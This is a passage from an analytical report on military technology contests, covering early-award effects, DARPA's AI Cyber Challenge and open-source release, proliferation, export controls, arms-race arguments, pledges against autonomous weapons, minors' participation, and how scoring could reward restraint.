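Open awards did better than conventional ones, although they were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000. The younger firms they attracted don't seem to explain the whole difference, because winning an open award also raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points among 507 firms that had previously applied for conventional awards. The main estimate of the effect on contracts has a wide margin of error. Rathje worked for the air force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study. These roles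 gave them access to confidential scores but also connected them to the programme.

Anduril's first contract with the US government was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023, it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. It already had private investors and might have grown without the award, so the comparison between winners and narrow losers is more informative than any single success.

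The study shows that a small, early award can bring new companies into defence, which is one of the main hopes for autonomy contests. However, the air force paid these firms to do research, while a prize pays only for a result. The air force's "open" awards also let firms choose the problem. DARPA's desert race set the problem but let teams choose the method, so it falls somewhere between open and conventional awards. The Gauntlets are closer to conventional awards, since the Pentagon has already decided that it wants cheap attack drones.

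Howell and colleagues measured how winning affected firms that had already applied. They did not measure how a competition affects the losers or a whole field of research, and they did not follow individual engineers.

### What the auditors have checked

Official audits have focused more on the Pentagon's research and buying than on its prizes, and they have often found poor records. GAO (2015) could not reliably determine how many of 150 completed DARPA programmes had led to something the armed forces used, because DARPA defined and tracked such transitions inconsistently. In February 2025 GAO reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which later launched the Orchestrator challenge, had limited ability to assess its progress.

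Contest winners may receive a prototype agreement, a flexible contract outside the usual purchasing rules. The Pentagon's commitments under agreements of this type, for both prototypes and production, grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. Lyskawa (2025) reports in *GAO Says DOD Lacks Crucial Info On Prototype Deals* that the Pentagon does not track whether prototype deals lead to production contracts. It would therefore struggle to count the contest winners that ended up supplying troops.

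Most figures on prizes come from the people who run them. Federal law requires the White House to report to Congress on prize competitions every two years, according to GSA's *Prize competitions*, but these reports cover activity and are not an independent check on results. An army official told Inside Defense that just over $20 million in prizes from xTech, the army's contests for small companies, had led to nearly $180 million in follow-on contracts. That total presumably includes contracts the companies would have won without a prize. Comparing winners with companies that narrowly lost, as was done for the air force awards, could show how much of the total the prizes caused.

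Some individual results are easier to trace. CSET reports that the winner of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge later received Pentagon contracts worth $8 million and $45 million for its software, which together is slightly less than DARPA's budget for the contest. After a 2008 prize for lightweight power packs that soldiers could wear, the Pentagon counted seven organisations that had not worked with it before.

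DARPA told Congress that its car races had attracted many young people to national security problems, but it only predicted the effect on recruitment, saying that benefits would follow "for many years as this group enters the work force". Stine quotes this assessment, which gives no figures.

### How to measure recruitment

Public information about entrants' careers comes mainly from lists of founders, news profiles and company announcements, which mostly cover people who became successful. A sound study would apply the air force method to people instead of firms, comparing applicants just above a contest's cut-off with those just below it.

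The sponsor would have to start before it chose anyone. It would need to record:

- each applicant's score and the exact cut-off
- age, education, citizenship and current employer
- earlier defence work, and interest in doing more
- employer and type of work in each of the next five years, including any new company and its military contracts
- any contact with the sponsor's recruiters, and any job offer

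The sponsor would also have to keep the losers' records. Howell and colleagues could not use several years of air force scores because someone had accidentally destroyed them.

The basic calculation is simple:

effect on recruitment = share of narrow winners in defence work − share of narrow losers in defence work

If 25% of the people who narrowly qualified worked in defence five years later, compared with 15% of those who narrowly missed qualifying, a study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-percentage-point effect, by a standard calculation. It would need more if teammates tended to take jobs together, as Google's early hires did.

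Finals have too few teams to estimate how much of the progress and hiring a contest caused. An early round would work better, such as the one in 2005 when DARPA visited 118 teams and initially invited 40. Researchers could also combine data from several contests, as Howell and colleagues did with many award competitions.

Even this study would miss part of the effect, because people who narrowly lost have also practised, met other engineers and perhaps heard from a recruiter. It would measure only the effect of getting further in the contest. To measure the whole effect, a sponsor could offer travel money and publicity at randomly chosen universities, then compare their graduates' careers with those of graduates from similar universities that it left out.

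Five years is long enough for most students to graduate and take a first or second job, but it would not cover the return of civilian expertise to the military, which took well over a decade after the car races.

### The objection that entrants work for nothing

Contests are cheap for sponsors partly because they never pay most entrants. Karim Lakhani, who co-wrote both TopCoder studies, told Xconomy (2009) that people in most competitions "spend way more money than they can make back". The 26 teams competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight spent more than $100 million in total, according to Brunt and colleagues. In 1848 English implement makers complained that even winning did not cover their expenses and lost time. Critics can fairly say that a sponsor with a large budget gets research from people who can less easily afford the loss.

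Lakhani argues that people compete for status, to test themselves, to learn and for fun, as well as for prize money, and there is good evidence for this. Only about a third of TopCoder's puzzle contests offered cash, and its managers saw little difference in performance when they did. Victorian manufacturers used the medals they won as advertising. Many entrants in the car races found sponsors while they competed and valuable jobs afterwards.

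However, these rewards are unevenly spread. Boudreau and colleagues describe a large gap in reputation between first place and every other position. Someone eliminated in the first round may learn a lot but gain little that an employer would notice. People without savings, free time or a supportive university may not be able to enter.

The answer is weakest for children. An adult engineer can decide whether a chance of recognition is worth months of unpaid work for an arms company, but a Russian pupil who makes parts for the front without pay, and whose contest results can improve a school-leaving exam score, is much less able to refuse.

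Sponsors can reduce the financial burden on teams by paying those that pass an early round. India's air force paid the same sum to every team that did so in its swarm contest, which avoids the complaint DARPA faced in 2007 about choosing which teams to fund.

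## Openness weighed against proliferation and arms racing

When a contest publishes its methods, rival armies and armed groups can learn from them too. This can add to *proliferation*, the spread of a military capability to states or groups that lacked it. How much a contest contributes to proliferation depends on what becomes public, who can use the published material, and whether anyone can defend against the result. The case for openness is strong for software that repairs security flaws and weaker for software that could fly attack drones. There is less evidence that public contests cause arms races. The arms-race argument applies best when a sponsor announces an ambition and then hides the results.

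### How capability spreads from a contest

| What spreads | Who can use it | How quickly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | teams with their own engineers | months | Stanford's account of Stanley |
| Code | smaller teams able to adapt it | days to run, longer to adapt | Delft's MonoRace |
| Trained people | employers who can hire them | years | Google's first car team |
| Cheap parts | anyone who can pay | years, until the price falls | Velodyne's spinning laser |
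| Proof that a task is possible | anyone with a research budget | at once | any public win |

Papers mainly help people who already have engineers. Stanford published the steering rule used by Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, but a reader still has to write the software, fit out a car and test it for months. Published code saves much of that work, so less skilled teams can use it. Trained people know things that never reach a paper, but each works for one employer at a time, and citizenship rules keep many of them out of foreign arms companies. Once a part is cheap, a buyer doesn't need to know anything about the contest that produced it.

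A sponsor can't hide the proof that a task is possible unless it runs the contest in secret. Rival research managers can use that proof to decide which idea to fund. The University of Zurich withheld the code of Swift, its racing drone, but Swift's 2023 results still showed that software could beat champion pilots. Two years later TU Delft had a faster system, though it might well have built one without Swift's example.

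### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out how to judge whether publishing research will cause more misuse than it prevents. They assess how much attackers would benefit by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to do it themselves.

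Which groups benefit from a release depends on what researchers publish. A new idea helps strong groups that had nearly found it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. A trained network helps groups that lack the computing power to train their own. In drone racing, few groups face that barrier, because a single workstation was enough to train Swift.

Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and they can put it in place at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with drone attacks on airports and oil facilities, where nobody can simply block a drone's path because it can approach many points from many directions. Their extreme case is nuclear engineering, where the blueprint of a centrifuge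 for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion does not show that publishing is harmful overall.

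Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers deciding whether to release their work to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the defence, often given by researchers, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. To justify releasing MonoRace's code by that test, Delft would need to argue that the field is better off when everyone releases such code, not just that other laboratories were close behind.

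### The AI Cyber Challenge as a test

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) is the clearest test of compulsory openness. Its entrants built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Teams could compete in the final and accept prizes only if they agreed to release their systems afterwards under an open-source licence (DARPA, 2024).

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers drew the tasks from 24 real open-source projects, including the network tool Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws. A team could earn 3 to 6 points for a repair, but only 1 or 2 for an input that proved a flaw existed. This scoring pushed teams towards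 defence, because attackers need such inputs but have no use for repairs.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

Teams spent about $152 per task and took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12. The organisers reported the flaws privately to the software's maintainers and kept the details secret until a repair was out or 90 days had passed.

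DARPA wanted the tools to reach defenders quickly. Its director, Stephen Winchell, argued that finding and repairing flaws by hand is slow and expensive, while attackers were already using AI. Four of the seven teams released their systems on the day of the results.

The release also let outsiders check the work. Zhang and colleagues read the code of all seven systems and found that reliability had mattered as much as clever methods. They estimated that a system using ordinary techniques would have placed in the top three if it had run without breaking down. They also found repairs that passed every automatic test but were still wrong, because they stopped the crash without removing its cause or changed what the program did. Even two of the more accurate systems got 16% to 21% of their repairs wrong. Several of the researchers had built competing systems and others had helped run the contest,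 so the review was not fully independent, but anyone can check its findings against the same code.

### What happened to the released software

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android. DARPA paid $830,000, or $10,000 a flaw.

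This is good evidence that the systems work outside the contest, but weak evidence for compulsory release, because the teams that built the systems did the work and could have done it with private code. A better test is whether strangers use the software, and there is little evidence of that. *OSS-CRS* (2026) explains that the finalists had built their systems around the contest's cloud infrastructure, so other people could not easily run them. The paper presents a common framework that removes this dependence. Its developers moved the winning system onto the framework and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. Even that work came from a laboratory at Georgia Tech, which had helped build the winning system.

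Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some companies think their own staff are sufficient, and others can't get permission. Many run customised equipment that is hard to patch, so a public tool that finds flaws may help attackers sooner than it helps these companies. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success with medical devices, working with the US health department.

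DARPA also supported teams that wanted to sell their technology, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. Theori, a finalist, now sells its system. So compulsory release didn't stop the company from building a business, although the concern that it would is one of the main objections to requiring release.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, warned that attackers could also benefit from the same tools. Zhang and colleagues list ways this could happen, including adapting a system to write working attacks automatically. No published account appears to link an attack to a finalist's software, although attackers have little reason to reveal what they use. Attackers will also have other options as general AI models improve. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good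 at finding serious flaws. DARPA had required the release of tools for much the same task a year earlier.

On balance, DARPA's decision looks right because the tools repair flaws as well as find them, defenders can distribute a patch at little cost, and the teams disclosed real flaws privately. A contest for attack drones would meet none of these conditions.

### What openness gains for the sponsor

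Open entry brought in some of the best teams. KAIST won the Robotics Challenge. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, included researchers from KAIST, Samsung Research and another Korean university. Theori has staff in the United States and South Korea. If DARPA had admitted only Americans, KAIST could not have competed and Team Atlanta would have lost its Korean members.

Open contests also bring large civilian benefits when the technology has a civilian market. DARPA's publicity and the papers it required contributed to the development of driverless taxis, which benefit passengers whether or not the army ever fields driverless trucks. Such benefits are a reason for openness even when a rival can read the same papers. They are smaller for technologies with no civilian market, such as dogfighting software or one-way attack drones.

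### Who gains from cheap autonomy

According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael Horowitz, the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Few navies operate aircraft carriers because carriers require a lot of money and organisational change. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to take up. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda, a newer organisation, did.

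Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that software spreads more easily than hardware, and that technology with commercial uses spreads faster than technology with only military ones. If military AI comes mainly from civilian AI, the first country to develop it will not keep its lead for long. An open contest for dual-use technology speeds this spread, so the sponsor gives up part of any lead it gains.

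Armed groups can already obtain small attack drones. In March 2026, according to an article in Asia Times by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, an Iran-backed militia used FPV drones near Baghdad to hit a parked American medical helicopter and destroy an air-defence radar. Defences are clumsy by comparison, such as the anti-drone nets Ukraine plans to hang over about 4,000 kilometres of key roads by the end of 2026.

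Larger drones put defenders at a similar cost disadvantage. Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* compares a $4 million Patriot interceptor with the $35,000 Iranian Shahed drone it shoots down. The interceptor costs about 114 times as much. Even the cheaper Coyote interceptor costs $125,000.

Armed groups that can already afford drones are still limited mainly by piloting skill and the radio link. The best argument against publishing racing code is that it could remove these obstacles, since software that flies the drone by itself would reduce dependence on both.

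Current racing code would be only partly useful for building a military drone. MonoRace relies on mapped gates, which a drone wouldn't have on a road near Baghdad. A small cell probably couldn't adapt the code for outdoor use, and a large military could write its own, so the most likely beneficiaries are drone makers in middle-sized states and well-funded militias with a few good engineers. They also have the free flight software that both sides in Ukraine already use, so another release would help them less than it would have ten years ago.

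The weak may not gain the most. Horowitz points out that rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, have strong reasons to replace soldiers with machines. They can also buy drones in large numbers. Cheap autonomy may help an armed group against a convoy but help a wealthy army more overall.

A sponsor loses most from openness when it is slow to use its own results. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a way to find targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield and overtook the British. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy institute, studied the barriers that will slow the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as its example. Two decades after the desert races, the army's driverless trucks were still not in service, and every other army could read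 the teams' papers in that time. The delay suggests that slow adoption is a real problem.

### What American export rules allow

US law can treat explaining something to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the same American laboratory. Two sets of rules apply. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to make them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover many other goods and technologies, including those with both civilian and military uses.

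The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) both exempt most published information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the EAR, states in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that published information needs no licence under those rules, apart from some encryption code. The ITAR exempt information that anyone can find in libraries, bookshops or patents. However, Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to a country under embargo may require a licence. The EAR also limit the exemption for files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Lawmakers could start from that provision if they wanted to restrict ready-to-fly attack software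 without restricting papers.

The exemption for *fundamental research* matters most to university teams. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to results that researchers intend and are free to publish. The exemption doesn't cover controlled information that researchers receive at the start, and it lapses if they decide to keep the results secret.

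Helping a foreign team carries more legal risk than publishing a design. Shomali (2023), in *CPLC US Export Control Compliance Review and Guidance*, advised the organisers of a student contest for rockets that land themselves. Rockets fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a licence for a "defense service", meaning help to a foreigner in designing, building, testing or using a weapon or related item. An American team may post its engine design online, and a French team may read it. But an American student who then helps the French team repair its engine could be providing a defence service, even though the design is public. In Shomali's reading of official guidance, foreign students on an American university's team may take part freely in its research while working in the United States.

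The organisers responded by requiring every team to publish its work at least once every three months and by banning the use of unpublished technical data and proprietary weapons parts. This creates a record that the work is fundamental research. However, that classification rests on a lawyer's opinion, and the State Department has complete discretion to interpret the export rules differently. The ITAR exemption also covers only research at accredited American universities, so a start-up or a group of hobbyists could not rely on it.

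Other organisers limit what foreigners can touch, or who can enter:

- **Citizenship rules** exclude people whom the organisers think they cannot legally supply or assist. Anduril's race bars Russians, and DARPA's Lift Challenge limits foreign entrants.
- **Standard hardware** keeps the controlled item in the organiser's hands. Anduril's entrants write their own code and use the organisers' drone.
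- **Simulated tracks** let teams compete without shipping a robot. The Department of War invited teams "from around the world" to the underground contest's physical and virtual tracks.
- **Closed contests** admit only selected companies, as the AlphaDogfight Trials and the Orchestrator challenge did.

Some of these precautions can weaken the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists a bar on non-citizens among the security controls that can keep government-funded research from counting as fundamental until the researchers have met the control and are free to publish. A secrecy clause can have a similar effect. The AI Grand Prix lets entrants build on open-source software if they declare it, but they need Anduril's approval to release information about the competition. If that restriction covers their technical results, the results may not qualify as fundamental research while it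 lasts. If the work is subject to export controls, a university team could then need a licence to share some of it with a foreign colleague.

### The arms-race argument

Critics of military contests can make an argument in three steps:

1. A government offers a public prize, which tells its rivals what it wants and roughly when.
2. The rivals cannot tell how close it is to succeeding, so they assume the worst and speed up their own programmes.
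3. Each side fears falling behind and fields its systems before it has tested them properly.

Horowitz gives the best support for the middle step. He argues that progress in AI is harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so countries tend to overestimate their rivals. He expects pressure to race however fast the technology spreads. If it spreads slowly, countries fear a lead they cannot close, and if it spreads quickly, they have to race to keep up. He was writing about military AI in general, not about contests.

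A prize reveals intent, but rivals can usually see much larger signals. A foreign planner would learn far more from the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous warfare than from the Orchestrator prize.

There is little evidence that rivals respond to contests. China's contests resemble earlier American ones, but a government may copy a good format without feeling threatened. Countries have reacted much more clearly to war, where they can see whether a weapon works without a contest. Russia began making its own version of the Shahed soon after the drone appeared in 2022. The United States later copied it too, took the copy through the Pentagon's purchasing system in 18 months and used it against Iran in 2026.

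The AI Cyber Challenge offers some evidence that competition can lead teams to check their work less. Teams earned full points for an immediate submission and half for a last-minute one, but the penalty for errors was light. A team with half its submissions wrong on a task lost about 6% of its score for that task, and one with 60% wrong lost about 13%. Zhang and colleagues found that only 32% of repairs by Theori, which came third, were correct, as were 23% of the fourth-placed team's. Most of the bad repairs came in bursts on one or two tasks, so these teams were not careless throughout. Still, a sponsor that wants careful work needs to penalize mistakes heavily.

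That evidence concerns scoring, and governments may behave differently when they decide what to field. Contests can also add testing. DARPA held three unscored practice rounds before the cyber final, and in the Gauntlets military operators try out attack drones before the Pentagon orders them. The danger is greater when the timetable leaves no time for such trials, or when officials treat a win under easy conditions as proof that a weapon is ready.

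### Whether public contests reduce fear

Defenders of public contests reply that such contests make progress visible. If rivals overreact because they cannot see how far a programme has got, public results should calm them. It was public knowledge after the 2004 desert race that no entrant had come close to finishing. The teams' later papers described failures as well as successes, and a government worried about American robots could read them.

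Openness can reassure rivals only if the sponsor publishes enough to show the technology's limits. The 5–0 score in the AlphaDogfight Trials was reported much more widely than the explanation that the software had perfect information about its opponent. A foreign air force that saw only the score would have had more reason to worry. Even complete contest results don't cover classified programmes or show how many weapons a country has built.

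The Orchestrator challenge gives rivals the least reassurance. The Pentagon has published its ambition but no results, so rivals cannot tell whether the software works, and Horowitz expects them to assume the worst in that situation. Publishing failure rates and test conditions would reduce the uncertainty without revealing any code.

The other reply is that armed forces would develop the same technology in secret anyway. For the largest militaries, this is probably true of the general direction of development. The Pentagon, for example, was paying for air-combat software outside the AlphaDogfight Trials. The argument is less convincing about speed, because a public contest can bring in people and ideas that a secret programme would miss. And if every government reasons this way, none will hold back, which is the same weakness Shevlane and Dafoe found in the excuse that somebody else will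 publish. But a single country that cancelled its public contests and kept its secret programmes would probably slow military competition very little, and its rivals would have to guess at more of what it was doing.

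## How contests change what people accept

A contest can also change what soldiers, engineers and the public regard as normal. This effect leaves few records, and most claims about it come from sponsors. Scoring rules are easier to examine because they are a written record of what a sponsor rewards. Most military contests have rewarded speed, distance or hits, and hardly any have given points for holding fire.

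### Acceptance inside the military

In December 2005, DARPA used the Pentagon's inner courtyard to display the five vehicles that had finished its desert race. Three months later, it told Congress that through such events the contest had "served to promote acceptance of unmanned ground systems within the Defense community". It compared these systems with unmanned aircraft, which it said the military had come to accept as "essential partners in the air".

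DARPA was giving an opinion of its own contest, and it offered no survey of officers to support it. The display was also selective, since visitors saw the five finishers but not the 18 vehicles that had broken down, crashed or got stuck. Even if the display persuaded the officers who walked past, it did not lead them to buy much. The army still has no driverless supply trucks in regular service.

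Acceptance of unmanned weapons in general has gone much further. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services. Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the plans, according to Vincent. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in June and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

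The war in Ukraine is a more likely cause of this change than a car race two decades earlier. The Gauntlets are also an unlikely cause, because they began after the Pentagon had decided to buy attack drones in large numbers. They may still affect the soldiers who fly drones in them, who can try the drones before being ordered to rely on them.

### The pledges and Elon Musk

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, followed with a stricter pledge in 2018. The letter had asked governments to act, whereas those who signed the pledge promised that they themselves would neither take part in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

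Elon Musk signed both. In 2026 two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, reportedly won places in the Orchestrator challenge, the Pentagon's contest for software that directs drone swarms.

Whether this breaks the pledge depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The signatories objected to machines that decide to take a human life. If the software only passes on a commander's orders, Musk could argue that no machine makes that decision. But the contest's final phase runs from "launch to termination", and the signatories also promised not to support such weapons. According to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what the term means. A promise that depends on it is therefore hard to enforce. At the least, Musk's companies are now working much closer to such weapons than his signature suggested they would. The contest revealed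 that change, but there is no evidence that the contest caused it.

Google DeepMind also signed the 2018 pledge. Its parent company applied to the same contest, won a place and withdrew after an ethics review.

### University limits in Japan and Germany

The Science Council of Japan, the country's main academy, declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war. It reaffirmed this in 2017, after the defence ministry began offering grants to universities, and asked universities to review such projects before accepting them. The statements are not legally binding, but they are part of the background to SCHAFT's founders leaving the University of Tokyo. In June 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law to turn the council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026. Opponents feared that the council would lose some of its independence.

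About 70 German universities have adopted "civil clauses", which commit them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024, so the limits now differ by state.

Contests can bypass both kinds of limit, which mainly govern grants and official university projects. A student can enter Anduril's race at weekends without asking the university to sign anything. A laboratory can enter a military agency's contest because the task is civilian, as a University of Tokyo team did in DARPA's rescue-robot final. To close this gap, a university would have to decide whether its rule covers the sponsor, the task or the likely use, and each choice would exclude different contests.

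### Sport or an open choice

Some critics object that military contests make weapons work look like sport. Entrants get rivals, a leaderboard and sometimes a crowd, but they don't see the people a weapon might kill. An engineer who would turn down a job on attack drones might happily spend months making a racing drone faster. The Georgia Tech student who said his team was entering Anduril's race for fun was probably sincere, and that sincerity worries critics.

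Defenders of these contests can reply that a contest lets people choose defence work openly. Anduril put its name on its race, and entrants can leave when they like and keep their code. Engineers on civilian projects often have less choice. Armies used ArduPilot, the free autopilot software, even though its developers forbade their team to help turn it into a weapon.

No study seems to have measured whether entrants' views of weapons work change during a contest. The defence that entrants make an open choice is convincing only when the sponsor tells them what their work is for and doesn't make them hide it. India's air force asked student teams to deliver medical supplies, then ordered attack drones from one of the companies that took part. In Russia, a finalist said organisers had forbidden his team to say that its project was for the war.

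### The dispute over minors

School pupils have taken part since the first desert race. DARPA quoted a magazine's praise for entrants "ranging from high school students to veteran roboticists", and evidently saw the pupils as a sign of success. Anduril's race has no minimum age.

The case for admitting minors is that they learn engineering, that parents can refuse consent, and that a racing drone is not a weapon. Many would be building drones anyway. The founders of Neros were selling drone parts in high school, long before any army was a customer.

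The case against letting a 14-year-old enter an arms company's contest is that a child that age is poorly placed to judge what the company wants, even with a parent's signature. The contest also gives the company a friendly relationship with the child years before it could legally offer a job. In Russia, some pupils went from contests to military design work.

The UN protocol on children in armed conflict restricts recruiting minors into armed forces and sending them to fight, but it has no rule about a teenager who writes flight software or designs a drone at home.

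The two sides may be closer than they seem, because most objections concern recruitment and weapons work rather than the racing itself. A sponsor could let minors race but withhold their names from recruiters until they turn 18, and give them no tasks with a direct military use. Anduril's rules do not include this restriction on recruiters.

### The wildfire prize

Arms companies also enter civilian contests. XPRIZE, a non-profit that offers large prizes for solving problems it thinks markets have neglected, spent four years on a competition to detect and put out wildfires. The final of the competition's track for autonomous machines took place in Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026.

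Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* describes a contest in which machines had to find a dangerous fire hidden somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres and put it out within ten minutes. They also had to leave alone a decoy, such as a barbecue or a campfire. Of 29 qualified teams, five reached the final, and two of those withdrew before the trials began. One of the two was a partnership between Silicon Valley high school students and professional drone companies.

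Anduril missed its first two test fires. With less than two hours of its eight-hour trial left, the judges let it choose between withdrawing, showing only its firefighting drones, and trying again, and it chose to try again. The company eventually received $2.2 million, but nobody won the grand prize.

A sceptic would say that the contest lent an arms company legitimacy. Anduril competed alongside start-ups and teenagers to fight fires with Ghost-X drones, a model it also sells to the US Army. Software that picks out one dangerous heat source and ignores harmless ones is also useful for finding military targets. XPRIZE signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Paying for firefighting drones does not break that pledge, but it does help fund a company whose main business is weapons.

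Wildfires burned more than 18.5 million hectares in Canada in 2023, however, Mouallem notes, and a machine that puts out a fire in ten minutes would be valuable whoever made it. The test was also a poor advertisement for Anduril, because a reporter watched the company fail twice, and public trials of its weapons are much rarer.

Both can be true of the same contest. Whether the public gets a fair return will depend above all on whether fire services can afford to buy the system. If it never gets past the demonstration stage, the contest's main lasting result will be publicity.

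### What the scoring rewards

The wildfire contest required teams to distinguish a target from something that merely resembled one, which few military contests have done. Scoring matters because teams have limited time and spend it on what earns points. The link is even more direct in reinforcement learning, where developers turn the score into the reward that trains the software. Lockheed Martin's published reward for the AlphaDogfight Trials had no penalty for nearly colliding with an opponent, and one of its programs learned to attack head-on.

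The 2005 desert race was a partial exception. DARPA gave every semi-finalist an emergency stop, a wireless switch that let officials halt the vehicle from a safe distance. Each vehicle had to go through a stop test before attempting the qualifying course. On race day, a crew followed each vehicle in a pickup truck and could halt it if danger developed.

Stopping on command was a condition of entry, however, and earned no points. DARPA ranked the finishers by time, so teams gained nothing by making a vehicle stop faster or more smoothly than the test demanded. When officials halted the truck TerraMax at sunset, it waited overnight with its engine running and set off again on command at sunrise. DARPA presented this as an endurance record, the first time a ground vehicle had operated autonomously for more than 24 hours, but it also showed that the truck would stop and wait when told to.

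### A scored test of restraint

A contest could award points for restraint in the same way that it awards them for speed. The Arms Control Association lists requirements in the Senate committee's draft bill that would serve as a starting point, including ways for a person to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a system selected its targets. A test might look like this:

| Trial | What the organisers do | What earns points |
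|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | place mock ambulances and surrendering soldiers among valid targets | hitting only the valid ones |
| Changed scene | move a dummy civilian into view late in the attack | breaking off |
| Stop command | send real and forged orders without warning | obeying the real ones quickly and ignoring the forgeries |
| Lost link | jam the radio in mid-flight | doing what the operator set in advance, such as landing in a safe area |
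| Boundary | put an easy target just outside the permitted area | staying inside |
| Record | ask for the data behind each decision | a log that an outsider can check |

The contest includes forged stop orders because a drone that anyone can stop is easy to defeat. Russian programmers disabled mid-air shutdown for that reason. A contest that rewarded drones for stopping without checking who gave the order would encourage a weakness that soldiers would later remove.

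The size of the penalties matters as much as the list of trials. Suppose a hit on a valid target earns 1 point, a hit on a forbidden one costs p points, and holding fire earns nothing. If the software estimates that a target is valid with probability q, attacking raises its expected score only when

q − (1 − q) × p > 0, or q > p / (1 + p)

With a penalty of 1 point, the best strategy is to attack whenever the software is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 90% with a penalty of 9 points and 99% with a penalty of 99. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how much doubt is acceptable before a machine attacks. A team can't win with a drone that never attacks, because it scores zero.

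Reliability takes many trials to establish. Each entry in the second Gauntlet flew about 81 sorties. If a drone obeyed 81 stop commands out of 81, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 commands without a failure. Organisers could run many of these trials on the ground or in simulation, though a simulator may leave out whatever causes failures in the field.

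The main objection is that a contest with decoys cannot reproduce the judgements the law of war requires. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on how much civilian harm a commander expects and what military advantage the attack would bring. Teams might also learn to recognise the organisers' dummies instead of learning caution, so the organisers would have to change the dummies often and keep them secret. A good score would show only that a machine behaved well in those trials, but officials could easily mistake it for proof that the weapon is lawful. Even so, a sponsor that measures only hits learns nothing about how cautious a machine is until the weapon is in use.

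### US policy and the UN talks in late 2026

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association says this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), summarizing the policy in a letter to Hegseth, wrote that weapons must also work only within geographic limits and allow for termination.

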